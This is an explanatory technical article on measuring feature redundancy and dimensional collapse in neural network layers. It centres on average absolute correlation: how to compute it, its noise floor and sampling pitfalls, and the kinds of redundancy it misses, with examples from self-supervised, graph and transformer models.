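# Feature redundancy and dimensional collapse in neural networks, measured by average absolute correlation

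## What are feature redundancy and dimensional collapse?

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer between input and output, a hidden layer, produces a list of numbers for that input, the activation vector, and in current networks the list commonly runs to several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Each position in the list is a dimension of the layer, or a feature. (The word "feature" has another use in the field, for an abstract concept that a network encodes, such as "dog" or "past tense". Feature redundancy concerns coordinates.)

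Feature redundancy is the degree to which some of a layer's dimensions can be predicted from the others. A highly redundant layer may suffer from dimensional collapse, in which its output vectors still differ between inputs but vary in far fewer directions than the layer has dimensions. For example, a 2,048-dimensional layer has collapsed if its vectors all lie close to a 50-dimensional subspace.

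### The representation matrix

Run n inputs through the network, record the d activations of one layer each time, and stack the vectors. The result is the representation matrix Z, with one row per input and one column per dimension. (Some texts transpose it. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, puts measurements in rows and samples in columns, so formulas need care in copying.) A table with three inputs and two dimensions is enough to show all the statistics that matter. Let the first column be x and the second 1 − x, for x = −1, 0, 1:

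| Input | Dimension 1 (x) | Dimension 2 (1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

The column means are 0 and 1. The variance of a column is its average squared distance from its mean, which is 2/3 for both. The covariance of two columns is the average product of their deviations from their means:

$$\frac{(-1)(1) + (0)(0) + (1)(-1)}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}.$$

Covariance depends on units. If the same length is recorded in metres and in inches, the inches column has a much larger covariance with everything else. The Pearson correlation $r_{ij}$ removes the units by dividing the covariance of columns i and j by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). It always lies between −1 and 1, and in the table it is −1. Its square is the share of one column's variance explained by the best straight-line prediction from the other, so here each column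 determines the other completely. The sign doesn't affect redundancy, because negating a column leaves its information unchanged, so the usual summary, the average absolute correlation, drops the signs before averaging over pairs.

Correlation compares two dimensions at a time. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (Zollikofer, Egressy et al., 2024) defines redundancy more broadly, by how well a predictor can reconstruct each dimension from all the others together. The score is 0 when the others don't help and 1 when the reconstruction is perfect.

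The covariances of all pairs form a d by d covariance matrix C, with the variances on its diagonal. The variance along any unit vector u is $u^T C u$. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to those already found, until it has d directions. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. In the small table the eigenvalues are 4/3 and 0. The two coordinates sum to 1 for every input, so all the variance lies along the diagonal on which one coordinate rises as the other falls. For two columns of variance 1 and correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.9 puts 95% of the variance into a single direction.

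Many papers plot singular values instead of eigenvalues. For the covariance matrix C, the two are the same. The singular values of the centred matrix Z, however, are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of C, so the same network will look less collapsed in a plot made from Z than in one made from C.

### A point, a line and a round cloud

With two dimensions, we can plot each input as a point. If all the points coincide, every input has the same vector and both variances are zero, which is complete collapse. If the points spread out along a slanted line, each coordinate varies but either one determines the other, which is dimensional collapse. If they form a round cloud, there is no collapse, because the correlation is zero, the two eigenvalues are equal, and knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other.

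Features can lie along a line because the data vary in only one way. In Shlens's example, three cameras film a ball on a spring, and each records two coordinates. The six numbers per frame lie along one direction because the ball only moves back and forth. The shape alone can't show whether a network's features form a line for this reason or because the network has lost information about its data.

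Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) point out in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* that two-dimensional representations can collapse to a line in two ways. One dimension may be constant, or both may vary a great deal but in step. Checking the spread of each dimension detects the first case but misses the second. Pearson correlation detects the second but is undefined for the first, because its formula divides by zero when a column is constant. In both cases, an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix drops.

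In higher dimensions the definition needs a cutoff. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, call a D-dimensional representation of N samples dimensionally collapsed when it is effectively confined to r directions, with r smaller than both N and D, and the remaining eigenvalues are no larger than some small ε. They use near-zero eigenvalues because the variance in a trained network is never exactly zero. The condition on N matters in practice because N samples span at most N − 1 directions after the mean is subtracted. A 2,048-dimensional layer measured on 500 images will therefore have at least 1,549 zero eigenvalues, whatever the network is like. The choice of ε is a judgement call, which is one reason researchers often prefer a soft count of directions, such as effective rank.

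Li and colleagues also found that collapse varies in degree. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network with a 512-dimensional output, on subsets of the ImageNet photo collection of different sizes. With 1% of the images, they saw no collapse. From 5% upwards, about 80 singular values fell to zero, and a few hundred more shrank as the training set grew.

### Where the collapse happens

Much of this vocabulary comes from self-supervised learning. In supervised learning, a network is trained to reproduce the correct answer, or label, supplied with each input. In self-supervised learning, the task is derived from unlabelled data. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of predicting hidden words in a text and mapping two altered copies of one image to similar vectors. The image task has a trivial solution, called complete collapse,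 in which every image gets the same vector, so the copies match perfectly but the representation is useless. Every method of this kind needs a way to prevent complete collapse, but researchers in the early 2020s were surprised to find that dimensional collapse often still occurred.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, and later work kept much of its layout. SimCLR makes two views of each image through random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. An encoder, the main network, turns each view into a vector (2,048 numbers by default), and a projector, a small network on top, turns that vector into 128 numbers. Training minimises a loss computed on those 128 numbers, which pulls the two views of an image together and pushes views of different images apart. After training, the projector is discarded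 and only the encoder's output is used.

One of the encoder's and projector's outputs can collapse while the other does not, so a claim that a model has collapsed is incomplete without the layer. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) computed the covariance matrix of SimCLR's 128-dimensional projector output on ImageNet and found that a number of its singular values had dropped to zero, even though the contrastive loss pushes the representations of different images apart. The encoder's output collapsed only when they trained without a projector.

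Terminology also varies between papers. Jing and colleagues call the encoder's output the representation and the projector's output the embedding, while Zollikofer and colleagues do the reverse. Zollikofer and colleagues also call complete collapse "model collapse", but that phrase now usually refers to an unrelated problem, the decline of generative models trained on AI-generated data. Xie and Hu (2026) review that problem in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*.

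The standard test of an encoder is linear evaluation, in which the experimenter freezes the encoder, trains a single linear classifier on its output with labelled data, and measures accuracy on new images. Because the classifier can only take weighted sums of the output dimensions, it can do little to make up for information that the encoder failed to put in usable form. Li and colleagues put the test at roughly 16 hours on one graphics card, against ten minutes for a nearest-neighbour check. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues, 2026) still reports linear evaluation first, with 75.57% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

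Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, used linear evaluation to put numbers on the point, the line and the cloud. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with a loss that only pulled the two views together. To be able to draw the result they gave the projector just two outputs. With nothing done to those outputs, the dots fell on a single point. They then rescaled each output to variance 1 within every batch, which rules out a point, and the dots formed a line. Finally they whitened the outputs, a linear transformation that also sets the correlation to zero, and got a cloud. They repeated the comparison with 128 outputs:

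| Treatment of projector output | Shape with 2 outputs | Accuracy, 2 outputs | Accuracy, 128 outputs | Average standard deviation, 128 outputs | Average absolute correlation, 128 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Point | 28.56% | 35.44% | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Rescaled | Line | 69.52% | 70.85% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Whitened | Round cloud | 72.45% | 84.41% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Going from line to cloud raised accuracy by about 3 points with two outputs and almost 14 with 128, which makes sense because the larger output had far more unused dimensions to recover. In the top row, the completely collapsed network has an average absolute correlation of only 0.13, so a low value means little until one has checked that the dimensions vary at all. The accuracies also belong to a different layer from the other two statistics. A classifier fed a constant vector could do no better than 10% on ten equally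 sized classes, so the 28.56% must come from information left in the layers before the projector's output. Whitening changes the whole course of training as well as the correlations, so the gain is good evidence that whitening helped this set-up but weaker evidence that correlation had been hurting it.

### Similar rows and similar columns

Feature redundancy means that the columns of Z are alike, so different dimensions carry the same signal. This is easily confused with similarity between rows, which means that different inputs get similar vectors.

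The table of x and 1 − x has perfectly correlated columns but three clearly different rows. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two rows are, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the rows of the table it is 0.89 between A and B, 0 between B and C, and −0.45 between A and C. *Feature Overcorrelation in Deep Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a table of two rows, (1, 0) and (−0.1, 1.1). However, two points always lie on a line, so almost any two rows would give a perfect correlation, and at least three are needed for the correlation to be meaningful.

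Jin and colleagues study graph neural networks, which compute a vector for each node of a graph by repeatedly mixing it with its neighbours' vectors. Researchers had long blamed the poor accuracy of deep graph neural networks on over-smoothing, in which the rows, or node vectors, become indistinguishable. Jin and colleagues measured rows and columns separately. Over roughly the first ten layers, the average absolute correlation between columns rose from about 0.3 to 0.6 while accuracy fell. Their measure of distance between rows fell only from about 0.6 to 0.5, so similar rows were at most a small part of the problem in those networks.

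They also proved that if all the rows are exact multiples of one another, then so are the columns, and every correlation is 1 or −1 (leaving aside constant columns). The converse is false, as the table of x and 1 − x shows. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that over-smoothing implies over-correlation, which is too strong if "over-smoothing" includes rows that are merely very similar. For example, the rows (101, 101), (101, 99), (99, 101) and (99, 99) all have pairwise cosine similarities above 0.999, yet the correlation between the columns is exactly zero. The large shared mean makes the rows look alike, but correlation subtracts the mean. So unless the rows are exact multiples of one another, row similarity and column correlation need to be measured separately.

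*Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) measures both effective rank and cosine similarity in a network that processes each video clip as 8 time steps of 196 image positions, with a 768-dimensional vector for each. Effective rank, computed on one pooled vector per clip, measures how many directions the network uses to distinguish clips. Cosine similarity between neighbouring time steps measures how much the vectors repeat over time. Very similar time steps are a reason to process fewer of them, while a low effective rank is a reason to ask whether the layer needs all 768 dimensions.

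## How is average absolute correlation calculated, and what does a value mean?

Average absolute correlation, written a, measures how strongly two dimensions of a layer correlate on average, ignoring the sign. For a layer with d dimensions,

$$a = \frac{1}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} |r_{ij}|,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between dimensions i and j over the n inputs. The sum counts every pair twice, as (i, j) and as (j, i), and so does the divisor. A 768-dimensional layer has 294,528 distinct pairs. The result is 0 when no pair has any linear relation and 1 when every dimension is a straight-line function of every other.

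The calculation takes five steps:

1. Run n inputs through the network and record one layer's activations as the n by d matrix Z.
2. Subtract each column's mean.
3. Divide each column by its standard deviation, leaving out any column whose standard deviation is zero.
4. Multiply the transpose of this matrix by the matrix itself and divide by n. The result is the d by d correlation matrix, with ones on its diagonal.
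5. Drop the diagonal, take absolute values and average.

Suppose three dimensions have correlations r₁₂ = 0.9, r₁₃ = 0.1 and r₂₃ = −0.2. The average absolute correlation is a = (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4, but no pair is near 0.4. Dimensions 1 and 2 share 81% of their variance, while the other pairs share 1% and 4%. The mean squared correlation, q, gives strong pairs more weight. Here it is (0.81 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.29.

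Without the absolute values, the average in this example would be 0.27. If we negate dimension 1 and the next layer's weights on it, the network computes the same function, but the signed average changes to −0.4 while a stays at 0.4. The signed average can also be close to zero in a highly redundant layer. For example, if half of 512 dimensions equal some signal and the other half equal its negative, a is 1 but the signed average is −0.002.

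### Constant and nearly constant dimensions

The correlation of a constant column is undefined, so Jin and colleagues exclude such columns, as they state in a footnote. Some code instead adds a tiny number to the denominator, which turns the undefined correlations into zeros and lowers the average. For example, if 256 dimensions of a 512-dimensional layer are dead and the other 256 are copies of one signal, a is 1 over the live dimensions but 0.25 over all of them.

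Nearly constant columns are a harder problem, because the formula still returns a value for them and gives them full weight. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) studied variational autoencoders, networks that compress each input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it. The active dimensions, which carried most of the variation, had an average absolute correlation of only 0.03 to 0.04 with one another. Collapsed dimensions, whose variance was orders of magnitude smaller, averaged 0.17 to 0.23, both with the active dimensions and with one another. In one 128-dimensional code, only about 11 dimensions were active, so fewer than 1% of the pairs joined two active dimensions. An average over that whole code would mostly describe dimensions the network barely uses. The remedy is to set a minimum variance, and to state it along with the number of dimensions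 it removes.

### One formula under six names

Hua and colleagues call the measure "corr." and Jin and colleagues call it Corr(X). Zollikofer and colleagues call it Average Absolute Covariance (AAC), but it is the same measure because they standardise the columns first, and the covariance of standardised columns is their Pearson correlation. They also define a score for each dimension, which is its average absolute correlation with all the others. In the three-dimension example the scores are 0.5, 0.55 and 0.15, so dimension 3 is the least correlated with the others.

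*Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth, 2024) adopts the measure from Hua and colleagues and calls it "mean absolute feature correlation". The text describes the mean of the absolute off-diagonal entries of the correlation matrix, but the printed formula has no absolute-value bars, so implementing it as printed gives the signed average.

In *Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses*, Yang (2026) calls the same quantity ρ_off. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) applies "average absolute correlation" to the input columns of data tables rather than to hidden layers, to check whether a method for selecting columns picks redundant ones.

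| Work | Name | Columns | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | corr. | Projector output | Images |
| Jin and colleagues | Corr(X) | Final layer of a graph network | Nodes of the graph |
| Zollikofer and colleagues | AAC | Encoder output | Images |
| Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth | Mean absolute feature correlation | Encoder output | Images |
| Yang | ρ_off | Each layer of a vision transformer | Patches of an image |
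| *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* | Average absolute correlation | Input variables | Records in a data table |

### The noise floor

Even unrelated dimensions have an average absolute correlation above zero. Finite samples contain chance correlations, and taking absolute values stops the positive and negative ones from cancelling.

The size of this floor is easy to derive. Take two independent, standardised columns x and y, with n independent rows. Their correlation is the average of the n products $x_k y_k$. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average has mean 0 and variance 1/n, and for large n it is approximately normal. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. With σ = 1/√n this gives

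$$a_{\text{floor}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The number of dimensions doesn't appear. A wider layer has more pairs, which makes the average steadier without lowering it.

The approximation is too low for very small n. If the columns are normally distributed, the exact value can be derived geometrically, because the correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred columns. Centring confines a column of n numbers to n − 1 dimensions. With n = 2 only one dimension is left, so two rows always give |r| = 1 unless a column is constant.

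| Samples n | Exact floor, normal data | √(2/(πn)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.637 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 0.273 | 0.252 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Individual pairs can have much larger absolute correlations than the average. *Assessing time series correlation significance* gives the standard result that arctanh(r) is about normal with standard deviation 1/√(n − 3) when the n data points are independent and the two features are uncorrelated. At n = 1,000, one pair in twenty will therefore exceed 0.062 in absolute value by chance, which is almost 15,000 pairs in a 768-dimensional layer. A list of the most correlated pairs will therefore have entries even if none of the features are related.

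Subtracting the floor from a measured value overcorrects. If every pair had a true correlation of 0.025, then 1,000 samples would give a measured a of about 0.033, and subtracting the floor of 0.025 would leave 0.008, about a third of the true value. The mean squared correlation q is easier to correct. When correlations are weak, chance adds about 1/n to it, so subtracting 1/n roughly corrects it.

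The floor also depends on whether a script computes a for each batch or once over all the inputs. If it computes a on each batch of 256 inputs and averages the results, the floor is 0.05, however many batches it processes. If it accumulates the covariance matrix over all 50,000 inputs and computes a once at the end, the floor is below 0.004.

Measuring the floor is safer than relying on the formula. Clapham and colleagues do this for entropy by running their estimator on 5,000 artificial dimensions that carry no information, at the same sample size as the real ones. The equivalent for correlation is to shuffle each column of Z separately and recompute a. Shuffling destroys the relations between dimensions but keeps each column's distribution.

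Yang studied methods that speed up vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep one vector, called a token, for each. These methods merge or discard tokens as the layers go by. In unmodified networks, a stayed below 0.25 at every layer, which Yang takes to confirm that the dimensions are approximately independent. But for 196 patches, a common number, the floor (the value expected from independent dimensions) is 0.057 if the patches are independent, so a value near 0.25 would be well above it. Under aggressive merging with two of the methods, ToMe and MCTF, a reached 0.35 to 0.43 in the last layer. Removing tokens also shrinks the sample, which raises the floor. A 12-layer network that starts with 196 tokens and removes 13 per layer ends with 40, for which the floor is 0.13.

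Some of that increase could then be a small-sample effect, but probably not most of it, because a third method, PiToMe, stayed at 0.20 to 0.23 in the same tests. PiToMe also had the worst accuracy of all the methods, so a low value of a does not guarantee a good representation. Yang attributes the poor accuracy to PiToMe merging the right tokens but failing to protect the important ones.

### Tokens from one text are not independent samples

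Language models produce one vector per token (a word or part of a word), so a single long document supplies thousands of rows. These rows are much less informative than the same number of rows from separate documents, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and style, and a transformer computes each token's vector partly from the vectors of earlier tokens.

Statisticians know the problem from time series. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, show for brain scans that when each series correlates with its own past, the sample correlation between two series has fewer effective degrees of freedom than its length implies. If $\rho_x(k)$ is the correlation of series x with itself k steps earlier, the variance formula in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary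 time series* amounts to

$$\operatorname{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)\right].$$

Without autocorrelation this is 1/n again. When the autocorrelation fades by a constant factor per step, the sum reduces to a shortcut that *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses for weather data. It needs only the one-step autocorrelations, $\rho_x(1)$ and $\rho_y(1)$, and gives an effective sample size of

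$$N = n\,\frac{1 - \rho_x(1)\,\rho_y(1)}{1 + \rho_x(1)\,\rho_y(1)}.$$

If both autocorrelations are 0.8, then 1,000 tokens count as about 220 independent samples, and the noise floor rises from 0.025 to 0.054.

That shortcut is a rough guide at best, because activations may depend on text much further back than a constant rate of fading allows, and the dependence may change along the document. *Priors in Time* (2025) tests for such changes in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B by computing the cosine similarity between a token's activation and those of tokens 5 to 20 positions earlier, at many points in the text. If the pattern of similarities changes with position, no single autocorrelation function describes the text, and neither formula is justified.

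A simple way to limit dependence between tokens is to use many texts and take one token, or a few widely spaced ones, from each. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses about 33.5 million separately generated sentences from an artificial grammar and computes statistics at each position across sentences. Where the rows must include whole texts, the shuffling control should move each text as a block, because shuffling single tokens would break up the dependence and make the floor look too low. A thousand tokens from one document also show only how the dimensions correlate on that document's subject, and no correction fixes that.

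### What to report with a value

There is no universal threshold above which a layer counts as redundant. Interpreting a value such as 0.3 requires knowing how it was measured, because several details of the measurement can change it substantially.

- The layer, and in self-supervised models the side of the projector. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth, who moved the measurement from the projector output to the encoder output, found the results less clean but more informative about the part of the network that people keep.
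- Whether the measurement came before or after normalisation. Batch normalisation with fixed statistics shifts and rescales each column, which leaves every correlation unchanged. Layer normalisation rescales each row by a different amount and so can change them all.
- Whether each row is a token or an average over a text. Suppose two dimensions share a signal of variance 1 that is constant within a text, and each adds its own independent noise of variance 9 at every token. Token by token they correlate at 0.1. Averaged over 100 tokens, the noise variance drops to 0.09 and the correlation rises to 0.92.
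- The treatment of outliers. Standardising removes differences in scale, so a dimension with huge variance counts the same as any other. Extreme rows are a different matter. If two dimensions are unrelated on 999 inputs but both are 100 standard deviations above normal on one more, their correlation is 0.91. The first token of a text often has such extreme values in language models, so it matters whether the sample includes it.
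- The data. Correlations on training images can differ from those on new ones, and Zollikofer and colleagues standardise the two sets separately. Inputs can be redundant before any network sees them: the tabular study found baselines of about 0.27 for the columns of a dataset on diamonds and 0.12 for one on digits. It helps to report the same statistic for the raw inputs, where they come as a table.
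- The sample: the number of rows, the number of separate texts or images they came from, the dimensions left out for having too little variance, and the value of a after shuffling.

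## Which kinds of redundancy does average correlation miss?

Two layers can have the same average absolute correlation on the same inputs and still differ greatly in redundancy. The measure compares dimensions two at a time, detects only linear relations, ignores how much each dimension varies, and depends on the coordinate axes the network uses for its vectors.

### The choice of axes

Take two uncorrelated dimensions x and y with variances 4 and 1. Turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new dimensions are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The covariance matrix changes as follows:

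$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The correlation rises from 0 to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, but the distances between points stay the same and the eigenvalues are still 4 and 1.

The average absolute correlation a can be zero even in a badly collapsed layer. Suppose 10 of 512 dimensions have variance 1, the other 502 have variance one millionth, and no two dimensions are correlated. Then a is 0, although nearly all the variance lies in 10 directions. Randomly rotating the same vectors raises a to about 0.26. Conversely, rotating any layer's vectors onto their principal components brings a to exactly zero without increasing the number of directions that carry the variance.

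If all the dimensions also have the same variance, zero correlation makes every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix equal, and no rotation can change that. A low average absolute correlation is therefore much better evidence against collapse when the variances are similar.

Whether the axes matter depends on what the layer is for. The weights of a linear classifier can rotate along with the vectors, so linear evaluation gives the same accuracy before and after a rotation. But the common activation function ReLU sets negative values to zero one coordinate at a time, so its output depends on the axes. The axes also matter when shrinking a layer by deleting columns, and a is a sensible statistic for that purpose, though the eigenvalues are better for counting directions.

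### One dimension as a mixture of many

Zollikofer and colleagues turn their broader definition of redundancy, based on predicting each dimension from all the others, into two measures. For standardised columns, the linear redundancy of dimension j is the share of its variance that the best weighted sum of the others recovers:

$$\mathrm{LR}_j = 1 - \min_{b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(X_j - \sum_{i\neq j} b_i X_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

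LR is the average over all j. Nonlinear redundancy, NLR, has the same formula with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The three measures obey

$$a \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{LR}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{NLR}}.$$

The left inequality follows from predicting column j using only the column most correlated with it. If their correlation is r, this predictor explains r² of the variance. Using all the other columns can't do worse, so √LR_j is at least the largest absolute correlation, and hence at least the average one. Averaging over j preserves the inequality because a mean of square roots never exceeds the square root of the mean. The right inequality holds because a ReLU network with two hidden units can reproduce any weighted sum t as max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0).

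The gap between a and √LR can be enormous. Let d − 1 dimensions be independent, and let the last be their sum divided by √(d − 1). Every column is then an exact weighted sum of the others, so LR is 1. But only the last column correlates with anything, at 1/√(d − 1) with each of the others, which gives

$$a = \frac{2}{d\sqrt{d-1}}.$$

This shrinks as d to the power −3/2. With 512 dimensions it is 0.00017, far below the noise floor of 0.008 for 10,000 samples.

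LR exaggerates the problem here, because only one direction out of 512 is missing and deleting the last column removes all the redundancy. The collapse is more serious in a 2,048-dimensional layer whose columns are random mixtures of 100 independent signals. That layer has 1,948 empty directions and an LR of 1, but a is only about 0.08. The correlation between two mixtures is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, and two random lists of 100 weights are nearly perpendicular. With k signals, a is about 0.8/√k. A low a therefore doesn't rule out collapse to a hundred directions. LR is 1 whether a layer lacks one direction or nearly two thousand, but the eigenvalues distinguish these cases.

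In trained image models, the measures agree better than these examples suggest. Zollikofer and colleagues computed all three for several self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The correlation was 0.90 between a and LR, and 0.94 between LR and NLR. But when they made the projector deeper, LR and NLR of the encoder's output fell clearly, while a showed no clear trend.

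LR and NLR also take more computation. Zollikofer and colleagues sampled a fifth of the 512 dimensions, fitted the predictors on 80% of the inputs and scored them on the rest, which took between 30 minutes and two hours per method and dataset. The held-out inputs are needed because a regression with more columns than rows can fit any target perfectly on its training data. Computing a takes only one matrix multiplication, so it makes sense as a first screen, followed by LR when a is low but collapse is still plausible.

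### Relations that are not straight lines

Zollikofer and colleagues prove that if a is exactly zero, LR is zero too. NLR need not be. For example, let the first dimension, X, be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the second be X² − 1. X completely determines X² − 1, but their covariance, E[X³] − E[X], is 0 because positive and negative values of X cancel. X² − 1 gives the size of X but not its sign, so the best guess for X is 0. NLR is therefore 1/2, the average of 1 for predicting X² − 1 from X and 0 for predicting X from X² − 1.

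Zollikofer and colleagues use a similar example with three dimensions, X, Y and Z = ½(X² − Y²), where X and Y are independent and normal. They put its NLR at 1, reasoning that any two dimensions determine the third. But X and Z determine Y only up to its sign, and Y and Z determine X only up to its sign, so the value should be 1/3. Their conclusion still holds, because it requires only that NLR be above zero while LR is zero. NLR reaches 1 if X and Y are independent coin flips, scored +1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of these determine the third, yet every pair is independent, so no pairwise statistic could detect the relation.

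According to *Shannon observables* (2025), a layer can organise its information about a label in different ways that all produce the same pairwise pattern. In the networks it covers, the label became readable from more and more single neurons during training. This kind of redundancy protects a network against losing neurons, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the networks more resistant to having neurons removed later.

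Nonlinear redundancy is also different from dimensional collapse. X and X² − 1 span two dimensions, and the second column lets a linear classifier separate inputs with |X| above 1 from the rest, which no single cut-off on X can do. A column that a neural network could reconstruct from the others may still help a linear classifier, which can't compute that column itself.

Experiments on removing nonlinear dependence have given mixed results. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026, *Radial-VCReg*) started with an X-shaped cloud of points in the plane, whose coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 but clearly dependent. A loss on variances and covariances alone left the points where they were, because it was already at its minimum. When they added a term that pushes the lengths of the vectors towards those of normally distributed data, the points spread out into something close to a round normal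 cloud. On CIFAR-100, the extra term raised a ResNet-18's linear-evaluation accuracy from 64.2% to 66.0% with a 512-dimensional projector. With a 2,048-dimensional projector, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 68.3%, which is within the variation between runs. Zollikofer and colleagues found no benefit from penalising nonlinear predictability. Average absolute correlation therefore misses nonlinear redundancy, but there is little evidence that this redundancy makes image models much less accurate.

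### Dimensions that barely vary

Correlation divides out each column's standard deviation, so a dimension that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. Suppose that only two of 512 dimensions vary much and that they are copies of each other, while the other 510 contain independent noise, each with a millionth of their variance. More than 99.9% of the variance lies along one line, but only one pair out of 130,816 is correlated, so the average absolute correlation is below 0.00001.

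Faint dimensions can also raise the average absolute correlation, as they did in the variational autoencoders that Clapham and colleagues studied. The faint dimensions correlated about as strongly with the active ones as with each other, so Clapham and colleagues suspected a shared source.

To test whether the faint dimensions carried any information, they trained one classifier on the active dimensions alone and another on all the dimensions after rescaling each to variance 1. The largest gains came from identifiable variational autoencoders, whose encoder receives the label along with the image. On smallNORB, a set of photos of toys, adding the faint dimensions raised accuracy from 63.8% to 96.7%, while adding random noise instead gave 61.2%.

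Some of that gain comes from recovering the label, which the encoder received as an input. But the faint dimensions also helped to predict properties unrelated to the label. For example, accuracy at predicting the size of a drawn shape rose from 41.0% to 51.2%. Ordinary variational autoencoders, which never receive the label, gained about 6 points on smallNORB.

A classifier's settings affect how much of the information in the faint dimensions it can use. Without rescaling, these dimensions need very large weights, which a standard penalty on weight size discourages. When Clapham and colleagues weakened the penalty, the gap in smallNORB accuracy between raw and rescaled codes shrank from 20.7 points to 0.4. The faint dimensions would have little effect on a nearest-neighbour method, because they add almost nothing to the distances. The decoder can't use them either, because it receives each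 code with random noise added during training, and with that noise the faint dimensions predicted the label no better than chance.

It therefore helps to compute the average absolute correlation twice, once over all dimensions and once over only those above a minimum variance. If the two values differ a lot, the low-variance dimensions are responsible, and whether they should count depends on how the layer is used.

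### Low-dimensional neighbourhoods in a full space

Suppose 512 features are computed from a single uniformly random angle θ: cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, and so on up to cos 256θ and sin 256θ. These features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so a is 0 and the eigenvalues are all equal. Both remain true under any rotation. But the data lie on a single closed curve, so around any point they vary along only one direction.

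Local intrinsic dimension measures this. Let F(r) be the probability that a random input's vector lies within distance r of a given point. On a line, doubling a small r doubles F. On a flat sheet it quadruples F, and in m dimensions it multiplies F by 2 to the power m. The local intrinsic dimension is this exponent m in the limit of very small r:

$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r\to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

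In *LDReg*, Huang, Campello and colleagues (2024) estimated the local dimension around each point as μ/(w − μ), where μ is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours and w is the distance to the furthest of these. If points are spread evenly, μ is about half of w on a line and two thirds of w on a flat sheet, so the estimates are about 1 and 2.

They compared SimCLR encoders on ImageNet with encoders from two other self-supervised methods, BYOL and MAE. BYOL trains a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, and MAE trains one to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, computed on encoder outputs for the ImageNet validation images.

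| Method | Encoder and width | Effective rank | Local intrinsic dimension | Linear-evaluation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ResNet-50, 2,048 | 470.2 | 18.8 | 64.3% |
| SimCLR, tuned | ResNet-50, 2,048 | 525.8 | 24.9 | 67.2% |
| BYOL | ResNet-50, 2,048 | 583.8 | 15.9 | 67.6% |
| SimCLR | ViT-B, 768 | 283.7 | 13.3 | 72.9% |
| MAE | ViT-B, 768 | 86.4 | 25.8 | 57.0% |

Among the ResNets, BYOL used the most directions overall and the fewest around each point. Huang and colleagues call this local collapse and propose a penalty, LDReg, that raises the local dimension during training. LDReg raised BYOL's local dimension from 15.9 to 22.3 and its accuracy from 67.6% to 68.5%. The other four models gained between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points in accuracy.

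These gains are consistent but small, and the table does not support using local dimension as a measure of quality. Of the three ResNets, BYOL has the best accuracy and the lowest local dimension, and MAE has the worst accuracy and the highest local dimension in the table. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. Compared with dimension estimated over large neighbourhoods, dimension estimated over small ones was a better predictor of both how well models generalised and how closely their representations matched those of other models and of human brains.

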